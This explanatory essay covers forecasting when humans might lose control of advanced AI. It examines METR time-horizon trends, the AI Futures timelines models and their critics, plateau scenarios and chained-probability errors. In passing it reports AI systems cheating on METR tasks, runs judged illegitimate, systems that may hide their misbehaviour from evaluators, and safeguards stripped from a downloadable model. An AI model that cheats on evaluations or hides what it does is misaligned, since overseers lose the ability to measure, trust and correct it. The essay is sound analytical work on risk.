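Forecasters no longer have to estimate the requirement from the human brain, because they can measure how AI capability has grown and extrapolate the trend. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon for this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of succeeding. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance.

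METR timed human experts on software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against task length to estimate each system's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months.

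Estimating a rough date also requires an assumption about the horizon needed for the milestone. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an 80% horizon of one year for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that fully automates software engineering. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's data file as of October 2026, lists an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 645-fold, or 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach one year in May 2029, 37 months later, and at seven months per doubling, in September 2031.

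Kokotajlo's requirement was three years until that April, when he lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the sum above, that one judgement moves the date about six months earlier.

The measurements have become much less reliable. Metavert notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, so the tasks can no longer separate the strongest systems. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein insisting that the measurement really is "extremely noisy". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on tasks. In its June report, METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest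 and highest are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of the recent trend.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its timelines model extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system as productive as a leading company would be if all its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With every parameter at its median, the model gave a date of September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially and January 2027 if they grew superexponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last.

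The superexponential version attracted most of the criticism. It made each doubling of the horizon 10% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all of them together take D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D months. With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether AI systems start with tasks that take an hour or a second.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, makes the choice of growth curve a central objection. It argues that this choice largely determined the forecast, that the data hardly constrained it, and that the forecasters had not justified it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, agrees about the curve. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when running the simulation, but still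 thought that models with known flaws could be useful.

The AI Futures Project argues for some curve of this kind. If AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length, the horizon has to reach infinity at some date, and an exponential never does. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when growth departs from the exponential or how sharply, and a forecast for 2027 depends on both.

The authors first replied that the criticism did not rule out superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility and would not move their overall median much. One of them later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly. In December 2025 they replaced the model. With median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031, and the AI Futures Project broke the five years down as follows:

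- About two years came from a smaller speed-up of research by AI before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had inflated the speed-up.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need. The old model had counted only labour.

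The critics were right that the earlier model was unreliable, but most of the correction came from changes unrelated to the superexponential growth curve they disputed, which is still the default in the new model. When Kokotajlo turned that curve off and kept his other settings, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030 even without superexponential growth.

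### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from projections of the leading AI company's compute and research staff. It then runs a loop:

1. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, and how good AI is at research taste, meaning the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
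3. Human and AI coders together produce code. The tasks that AI does badly hold up the rest.
4. Code and compute together produce experiments, so even unlimited coding labour leaves the company short of compute.
5. Experiments and research taste together raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Two parts of the loop slow it down. The first is that ideas get harder to find. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, S grows at a yearly rate of R ÷ S^β, where β measures how quickly research gets harder. With β at 0.5, a company that has quadrupled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

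Coding is only part of research, so a gain in coding productivity produces a smaller gain in research output. In a July note on how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026) works through a simple case in which AI makes coding M times as productive and changes nothing else. If coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time, research output rises by a factor of M^s. For someone who spends half their time coding, an eightfold gain in coding productivity therefore multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

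Few of the parameters come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They run the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges they find plausible, which produces a spread of dates for each milestone:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human AI researchers obsolete.
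- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI equals or beats the top human experts at almost every cognitive task.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

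The model tracks coding and AI research in some detail, but it derives general abilities from these only very roughly, as its developers acknowledge. This is a drawback for forecasting loss of control, because persuasion and military strategy may matter as much as programming. The speed of takeoff, the period between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, depends mainly on how fast research taste improves.

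### The medians and their revisions

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was late 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's was 2032, and Lifland gave a one in ten chance that it would arrive in 2085 or later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

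*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) brought the dates forward only slightly but changed how the group reaches them. Time horizons had become an awkward basis because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group added two other ways to set the requirement for the Automated Coder and now averages all three.

They give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

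The current uplift is the weakest input. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, which moves the date to spring 2030. It comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards because enthusiastic users were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, but the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, so the rise is hard to interpret.

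The other new method uses the leading developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index. The authors admit that the method leaves out profit margins and how much compute a company sells to customers, which also affect revenue.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves limited weight because the methods share the same projections of compute and research, and each forecaster chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

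A reader's comment on the update quotes Kokotajlo's dates from the forecast site in more detail. Using the uplift method, he put his median for the Automated Coder at October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. His overall median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third author, found the model overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

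Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and much the same evidence, yet their medians have stayed about as far apart as before. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". He has attributed much of their remaining difference about the Automated Coder to intuition. Recent progress in coding agents feels to Kokotajlo like a path to 2027 or 2028, but slower than that to Lifland.

Since August, all the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this, and others had not thought much about it. An unconditional forecast would give later dates, because it would allow for slowdowns imposed by governments or companies.

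### A simpler model as a check

Kwa built his own model partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which sets how superexponential the time-horizon trend is, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model has eight parameters and relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can do, without using time horizons.

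If f is that share, the odds f ÷ (1 − f) are proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. The odds are 1 at 50% and 99 at 99%, so going from 50% to 99% requires 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If effective compute grows at a constant 13-fold a year, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how capability turns into useful work. Kwa counts this and algorithmic progress as the two main uncertainties.

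In the full model, automation also speeds up research, ideas get harder to find, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His result supports the general range of the AI Futures dates, but it is not fully independent evidence because he took many parameter values from existing models.

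### From an arrival date to a loss by a date

A median date cannot go straight into a chain that has a deadline. The forecaster needs the probability of arrival in each year, and has to allow for the time left after it. If T is the deadline, the calculation is

The probability of losing control of advanced AI by year T is a sum over the years t in which that AI could arrive: P(loss by T) = sum over years t of P(arrival in year t) × P(loss within T − t years | arrival in year t).

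Published forecasts usually give the chance of arrival by certain dates, and subtracting an earlier date's figure from the next one gives the chance of arrival between them. Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so the chance of arrival in the five years between is 20%.

This invented example uses a deadline of 2032. The milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, and otherwise it arrives too late to affect the result. The chance of losing control is 10% within two years of arrival and 18% within four. For simplicity, the example ignores loss of control without the milestone.

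| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Years left | Chance of loss in that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 4 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 2030 | 30% | 2 | 10% | 3.0% |
| Too late to matter | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 6.6% |

Multiplying the 50% chance of arrival by 18% would give 9%, which is too high because it counts four years of risk in futures that have only two.

The total is very sensitive to the arrival dates. If both arrivals come two years later, the first leaves only two years of risk before the deadline and the second leaves none. The forecast falls to 20% × 10%, or 2%, even though AI is as dangerous as before. When the AI Futures Project moves its medians by a year or two, a forecast for a nearby deadline can change severalfold, while one for 2070 would hardly change.

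A forecast also has to count the risk from the right milestone. In the figures the reader quoted, Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI is about a year after his median for the Automated Coder. Applying a risk estimate for top-expert-dominating AI from the Automated Coder's date would therefore start the count about a year too early.

The example uses the same risk for the first two years after the milestone whether it arrives in 2028 or 2030, which may be wrong. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff because some parameters affect both. Kokotajlo is unsure about this and suspects that a late arrival could bring an even faster takeoff, since the world would have far more compute by then. A careful forecaster would estimate a separate delay curve for each arrival year, though few people could do this confidently.

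### What the trends cannot supply

The 18% and the 10% don't come from any of these models. The biggest omission is the probability that the systems are misaligned. Effective compute measures a system's performance, and two systems with the same amount could have very different aims. The curves also don't cover whether a misaligned system would act against people, or whether people would stop it.

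Misbehaviour is harder to extrapolate than capability, even though evaluators now record it. Metavert reports METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs illegitimate. But cheating on a test is very different from trying to take power, and developers can change the rate by training against it. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, because the systems might only have become better at hiding what they do, as Carlsmith feared.

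Misalignment may also affect the date. Halstead thinks it plausible that the Automated Coder will not arrive until AI systems have better alignment and judgement, because companies cannot hand all their coding to systems they do not trust. If so, its arrival would be some evidence that the systems had become more trustworthy, or at least seemed so to the companies using them. A forecaster who takes the date from one model and the probability of misalignment from a separate survey would miss that connection.

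## What if AI progress stalls or is interrupted?

Trend extrapolation gives a date for advanced AI by assuming that progress continues. An unconditional forecast of loss of control must also cover futures in which progress slows or stops, or an outside event such as a war interrupts it. The forecaster must estimate the probability of each of these futures and the remaining risk of loss of control in each.

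### Four ways for progress to falter

The risk depends mainly on whether AI ever becomes capable enough to escape human control, and when.

- In a temporary slowdown, AI reaches that level later than the trend suggests. This can remove most of the risk before a near deadline, but much less of the risk that control is ever lost.
- In a plateau below that level, capabilities stop improving, or almost stop, while AI is still too weak to escape control.
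- In a plateau above it, capabilities stop improving after AI has become capable enough. The dangerous systems remain in use.
- In an outside interruption, progress stops for reasons unrelated to any technical limit. A war might destroy chip factories, for example. Progress can resume once the cause has gone.

Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for humans to lose control of it, so two forecasters who both expect progress to plateau in 2028 could still disagree about whether AI will have reached that level by then. Deliberate slowdowns by governments or companies depend on policy and need separate estimates.

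### The plateau as a weighted average

If L is loss of control by the deadline, the simplest version has two branches:

P(L) = P(plateau) × P(L | plateau) + P(continued progress) × P(L | continued progress).

The invented example below has a deadline of 2035 and divides each branch in two. A slowdown or interruption that lasts beyond 2035 counts as a plateau.

| Branch | Probability | Risk within it | Product |
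|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau below the necessary level | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Plateau above it | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Slowdown or interruption, then recovery | 20% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 14% | 7.0% |
| All branches | 100% | | 9.0% |

The two plateau rows have a combined probability of 30% and an average risk of 2%. The other two rows have a combined probability of 70% and an average risk of 12%. The short formula therefore gives the same total: 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 12% = 9.0%.

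The risk during a plateau can be above zero, even in the first row. A plateau limits capabilities, but not the International AI Safety Report's other two requirements for loss of control, propensity and opportunity. Companies can still give existing systems more access and less supervision, and run many more copies as costs fall. Programmers can also get more out of the same model by giving it better tools. The forecaster may also have overestimated the capability level needed for loss of control.

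Assuming that a plateau carries no risk would lower this forecast only from 9.0% to 8.4%. The assumption matters more for someone who thinks a plateau is 70% likely. Their total would be 5.0%, and more than a quarter of that would come from the risk during a plateau.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assigned probabilities to both technical limits and outside interruptions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and estimated a 0.4% chance of it by 2043. Their definition excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive and cheap AI with uneven abilities.

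Their estimate multiplies ten factors, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Factor | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
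| 5. Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is correct. The five technical factors come to 1.06%, the five interruption factors to 37.7%, and all ten to 0.3996%.

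### How much the definition and the interruptions matter

Critics objected that this estimate depends heavily on the strict definition and the interruption factors. The arithmetic supports this objection mainly for the definition. Removing all five interruptions raises the forecast from 0.4% to 1.06%, or 2.7-fold. The model's third, fourth and fifth factors are included largely because the definition requires cheap AI that can do physical work throughout the economy. Removing those three while keeping the interruptions raises the forecast to 9.0%, or about 23-fold.

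Loss of control might not require any of the three. An AI system could break into computers or manipulate people without any robots, and a rich developer could afford to run a system that costs far more than $25 an hour. The probability of losing control by 2043 could therefore be higher than 0.4%. Christiano called the definition "relatively extreme" and argued that automating research and development would make AGI arrive radically sooner.

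In reply to a long critique of the essay, Sanders wrote that the first AGI systems would probably be expensive and uneven, and that they would come well before transformative AGI. This is a fair defence of the forecast as an answer to the essay's own question. It also means Sanders expects AI that might be dangerous some time before transformative AGI, the event to which the essay gives a 0.4% probability.

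The interruption factors drew two further objections, one of them about timing. If the first five conditions have only a 1% chance of holding by 2043, they will probably be met just before the deadline, if they are met at all, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders answered that the interruptions would happen earlier, during development, because the factors apply to a world that would reach transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing derailed it. This answers the timing objection, but he conceded that the estimated odds of a derailment over Taiwan might be too high, because he and Allyn-Feuer had relied too much on where chips are made today.

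The other objection was that the model allows events to delay AI but never to speed it up. A critic suggested three that might speed it up: an international race, an economic boom, and a superintelligent but expensive AI that makes the missing discoveries. If each independently has a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, and the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the forecast rises to about 3%, because the original estimate is so small that a single omitted route can outweigh it. Sanders called the point reasonable and agreed that including such events gives "much higher numbers".

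Anyone who uses the interruption factors for another deadline has to adjust them. Together they imply a 62% chance of derailment over 20 years. If the annual chance were constant, the chance over the nine years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035 would be about 36%. Derailment would not eliminate the risk of losing control. For example, a war might delay chip production while pushing armies to use their existing AI with less supervision.

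### The software and cost factors in late 2026

Evidence since 2023 has raised the first factor, the probability of having the necessary algorithms, well above 60%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability measurements, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The factor is still below 100% because it requires AI that can learn nearly any human task.

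The second factor, fast learning, has held up better. Sanders defended it by comparing the game program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero could practise very fast because a computer can simulate the game and tell who won. A self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where feedback is slow and expensive, so extra chips alone do not solve the problem. AI now improves fastest on tasks that a computer can simulate and score, and lags on tasks that need slow, expensive feedback from the real world.

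The 16% probability for the third factor, cost, looks much too low. This factor required software and hardware together to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. At Kwa's rate of fivefold a year, better algorithms alone would achieve this in about seven years, although that rate describes the cost of training AI, and the cost of running it may fall more slowly. Christiano also questioned the essay's starting point, because its comparison with the brain seemed to imply that AI needed millions of times more computation to match human vision, when AI already matched people on many visual tasks. Sanders replied that he did not consider AI unlikely to surpass the brain, and that it had already done so at some tasks.

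If a forecaster now gives 90% to algorithms, 60% to fast learning and 60% to cost, and leaves the other seven factors unchanged, the result is 3.4%, more than eight times the original. Even 100% for all three would give only 10.4%. But the other factors should probably rise too, because if the software arrives in the late 2020s, companies will have about 15 years to build robots, chip factories and power stations before 2043. Sanders himself said that the learning factor depended heavily on when AGI arrived.

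### The case for a plateau

The supplies of chips, memory and electricity for AI cannot keep growing at their present rate for long. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the rate that 80,000 Hours lists, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. All three supplies would have to keep up, and the scarcest would limit growth. Better chips ease the problem but probably don't remove it. A shortage would more likely cause a slowdown than a plateau, because researchers could keep improving algorithms, though with less computing power for their experiments.

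Data is another possible limit. Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet. They now also train AI by trial and error, which gets around the shortage of text for tasks where a program can check the answers.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's own measurements to argue that a plateau was plausible. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises at an increasing rate until a turning point and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The turning point fell in June 2025. They then tried a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for basic language ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that companies began training into AI in 2024. The language curve passed its turning point in November 2024, and they expected the reasoning curve to do so in June 2026. On this account, growth looked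 exponential only because reasoning improved rapidly as basic ability levelled off, and sustaining it would require another breakthrough.

The single curve has already failed. A curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the turning point, and the leading horizon in mid-2025 was roughly two hours, so its ceiling would be about four hours. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, starts at five hours. The model with two curves stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then levelled off, so the working-week horizon that METR reported in November counts against it too. A defender could still save the idea behind it by saying that a new breakthrough arrived in time. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and called continued exponential growth plausible.

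The best current argument for a plateau is that AI models do poorly on tasks that are hard to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to verify, because the results may take months to arrive and may still be hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours lists the gap in AI performance between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

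If that gap persists, it is unclear whether AI would stop above or below the necessary level. Success at hacking is easy to verify, since a break-in either works or fails, so AI could become superhuman at it while remaining poor at strategy. Keeping control of anything important against human opposition would probably take good judgement over a long period. Forecasters who think a few technical skills are enough should therefore worry much more about this kind of plateau than those who think AI would also need strategy.

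### The case against a plateau

The measured trend has not slowed. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks that leading models can finish, slightly shorter than the earlier trend's roughly four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and questions how much time horizons reveal about capability. Going from one-week to two-week tasks may be a bigger or smaller gain in capability than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. This weakens the claim that capability is growing exponentially, but models that finish week-long tasks are clearly better than those that managed two-hour tasks.

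Progress may even have sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused much of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. If METR is right, automated research could offset some of the limits on chips and data.

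This evidence makes a plateau in coding and other checkable work fairly unlikely within the next year or two. We can infer much less from it about judgement, for which METR has no comparable multi-year record.

### A plateau scenario without probabilities

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a plateau among its five scenarios. The plateau scenario assumes that larger models bring sharply diminishing returns once the good data runs out, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest.

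In the story, progress has flattened by late 2026. Companies turn to smaller, cheaper models that run on phones and laptops. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times as much computation as any public model has used. The scenario then splits:

- In "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people go on using the existing tools, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life.
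- In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a model of similar ability for anyone to download, and a research group removes its safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored versions on a huge scale, and the US authorities have to shut down infected infrastructure, at a cost of billions of dollars.

The second ending begins as a plateau and turns into a temporary slowdown. People direct most of the attacks in it, so it mainly describes misuse, but nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* concludes more generally that existing AI is enough to transform society, even without further breakthroughs.

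Özcan and colleagues give no probabilities, because they wrote the scenarios to help governments test their plans. A forecaster can use them to picture the plateau branch but needs another source for its probability. Two of the four assumptions already look wrong for 2026. AI agents now complete much longer tasks, and Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO", which is hard to reconcile with investors losing interest. The prediction that AI would learn to trick the programs that grade it has held up better.

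### How much one more year should change the forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods are close to a limit. If they are, the chance of another year of progress on trend is 50%. If they are not, it is 95%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a nearby limit after a year on trend:

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 18%.

Two years of continued progress would lower the probability of a nearby limit from 30% to 11%. A single year with no progress would raise it from 30% to 81%, a larger change because the forecaster had strongly expected progress. The size of that increase depends on how often flat years happen when no limit is nearby. If they happen 20% of the time instead of 5%, one flat year would raise the probability only to 52%.

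Limits in the test can also produce a flat year on a chart. METR's earlier set had so few long tasks that scores could have stopped rising while the models kept improving. The forecaster should also choose in advance which abilities to track, because another year of gains in coding is weak evidence against a plateau in judgement.

Changes of mood among forecasters are a poor guide to whether AI progress has stalled. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many experts turned sceptical of early AGI in 2025, then began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. It argues that over the same period "AI has neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall."

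Each year of progress also rules out plateaus below the level AI has already reached, so more of the remaining plateau probability lies above the level needed for loss of control. In the 2035 example, suppose a year of strong progress cuts the total probability of a plateau from 30% to 18%, with 6% below that level and 12% above it. If the risk within each plateau branch is unchanged, the two branches contribute 0.03% and 0.60%, or about 0.6% in total, the same as before. The probability of the other branches rises from 70% to 82%, and if their average risk stays at 12%, the overall forecast rises from 9.0% to 10.5%.

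## When does multiplying the steps give the wrong answer?

The chain rule always holds, but a forecast made by multiplying steps can still be wrong if the forecaster estimates the probabilities badly or if the event can happen without every step occurring. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that these mistakes are so common that nobody should forecast this way. He described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the steps leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

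His main example came from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

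One surprising result can't prove that 2% was too low in August, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting number might have been reasonable. He criticizes the estimates for the last two steps. Raising their combined probability to the market's 74%, while leaving the first four steps at 50% each, gives 4.6%, about three times Silver's product.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three faults, each with a different remedy. A forecaster may fail to condition later steps on earlier ones, overlook other routes to the outcome, or avoid probabilities close to 0% and 100%.

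### Failing to condition on earlier steps

Silver knew that later probabilities should assume success at the earlier stages. But Yudkowsky suspects that he pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won the early contests. Imagining a surprising event changes people's minds much less than experiencing it.

He was harsher about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities, and he replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each one conditional on the steps before it. For instance, he gave little weight to the risk that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers.

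A comment under Yudkowsky's essay explains why this is still difficult. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely reason is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. Nearly all the later probabilities would then need to change. Kaufman agrees that this is a drawback of the method and a reason to trust its results less.

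The same problem affects a chain of probabilities for loss of control. Suppose a forecaster gives only a 20% chance that alignment turns out to be very hard. At the next step, they have to assume that it did turn out to be very hard, and ask why. Perhaps developers understand their systems much less well than the forecaster thought. That would also make it harder to detect and stop a dangerous system, so the later probabilities should be higher than the forecaster's present view suggests.

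### Shared uncertainty

Links can depend on something that the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose a chain has two links, and their probabilities are either both 90% or both 10%, with an equal chance of each. The average for each link is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true probability is the average of the two products:

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 41%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the second probability is conditional on the first step happening. Before the first step, the two cases are equally likely. If the first step happens, the chance that the 90% case is the true one rises to 90%, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The probability of both steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%.

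The error grows quickly with the number of links.

| Links, all 90% or all 10% | Product of the averages | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% |

For two links with uncertain probabilities p and q, the general rule is

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance measures how much the two move together. In the example it is 0.16, the difference between 25% and 41%. It can also be negative. If one link is 90% whenever the other is 10%, the true probability is 9%, and multiplying the averages gives an answer almost three times too high. This could happen with AI if companies are afraid to use the systems that are hardest to control.

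Forecasters can fix this by splitting the forecast on the hidden factor, with one chain of probabilities for a world where alignment is hard and another for a world where it is easy. This requires more numbers, but each is easier to think about.

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show some sign of a shared factor. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of his six premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to rate the other as more probable too. This is weak evidence because there were so few reviewers, and it concerns their opinions rather than the events. Reviewers who were generally optimistic or pessimistic could produce the same pattern even if the events had little to do with each other.

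### Other routes to the same outcome

Silver's list also included a stage that Trump could skip. As the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* points out, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. A stage should be included in the multiplication only if the outcome can't happen without it.

If five independent routes to loss of control each have a 3% probability, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.97^5, or 14.1%. If the routes are not independent, the total could range from 3%, if they always happened together, to 15%, if no two could happen together. A forecaster who studied only one route and reported 3% could therefore be right about that route but understate the total almost fivefold.

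How much the missing routes matter depends on how broadly the steps are defined. Carlsmith thought power-seeking scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two to his 5%. In one, someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives his second premise requires. His later premises are broad enough to cover most ways AI systems could take power, so missing routes probably distort his forecast less than correlated steps do. Missing routes matter more for a forecast of loss of control in general, since people could also lose control through misuse or gradual dependence on AI.

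Adding up routes can also give the wrong answer. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, listing many routes and slightly overestimating each. If the true probability of each of the five routes is 1%, the total is 4.9%, and a forecaster who gives them 3% each gets a total nearly three times the true one. The post adds that people rarely do this sum openly, and instead say that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

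### Avoiding extreme probabilities

In March 2016, the market's 74% corresponded to roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky notes that these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. People who have read about overconfidence are especially reluctant to write 90% or 95%, but a long chain must include many such numbers if the outcome is at all likely.

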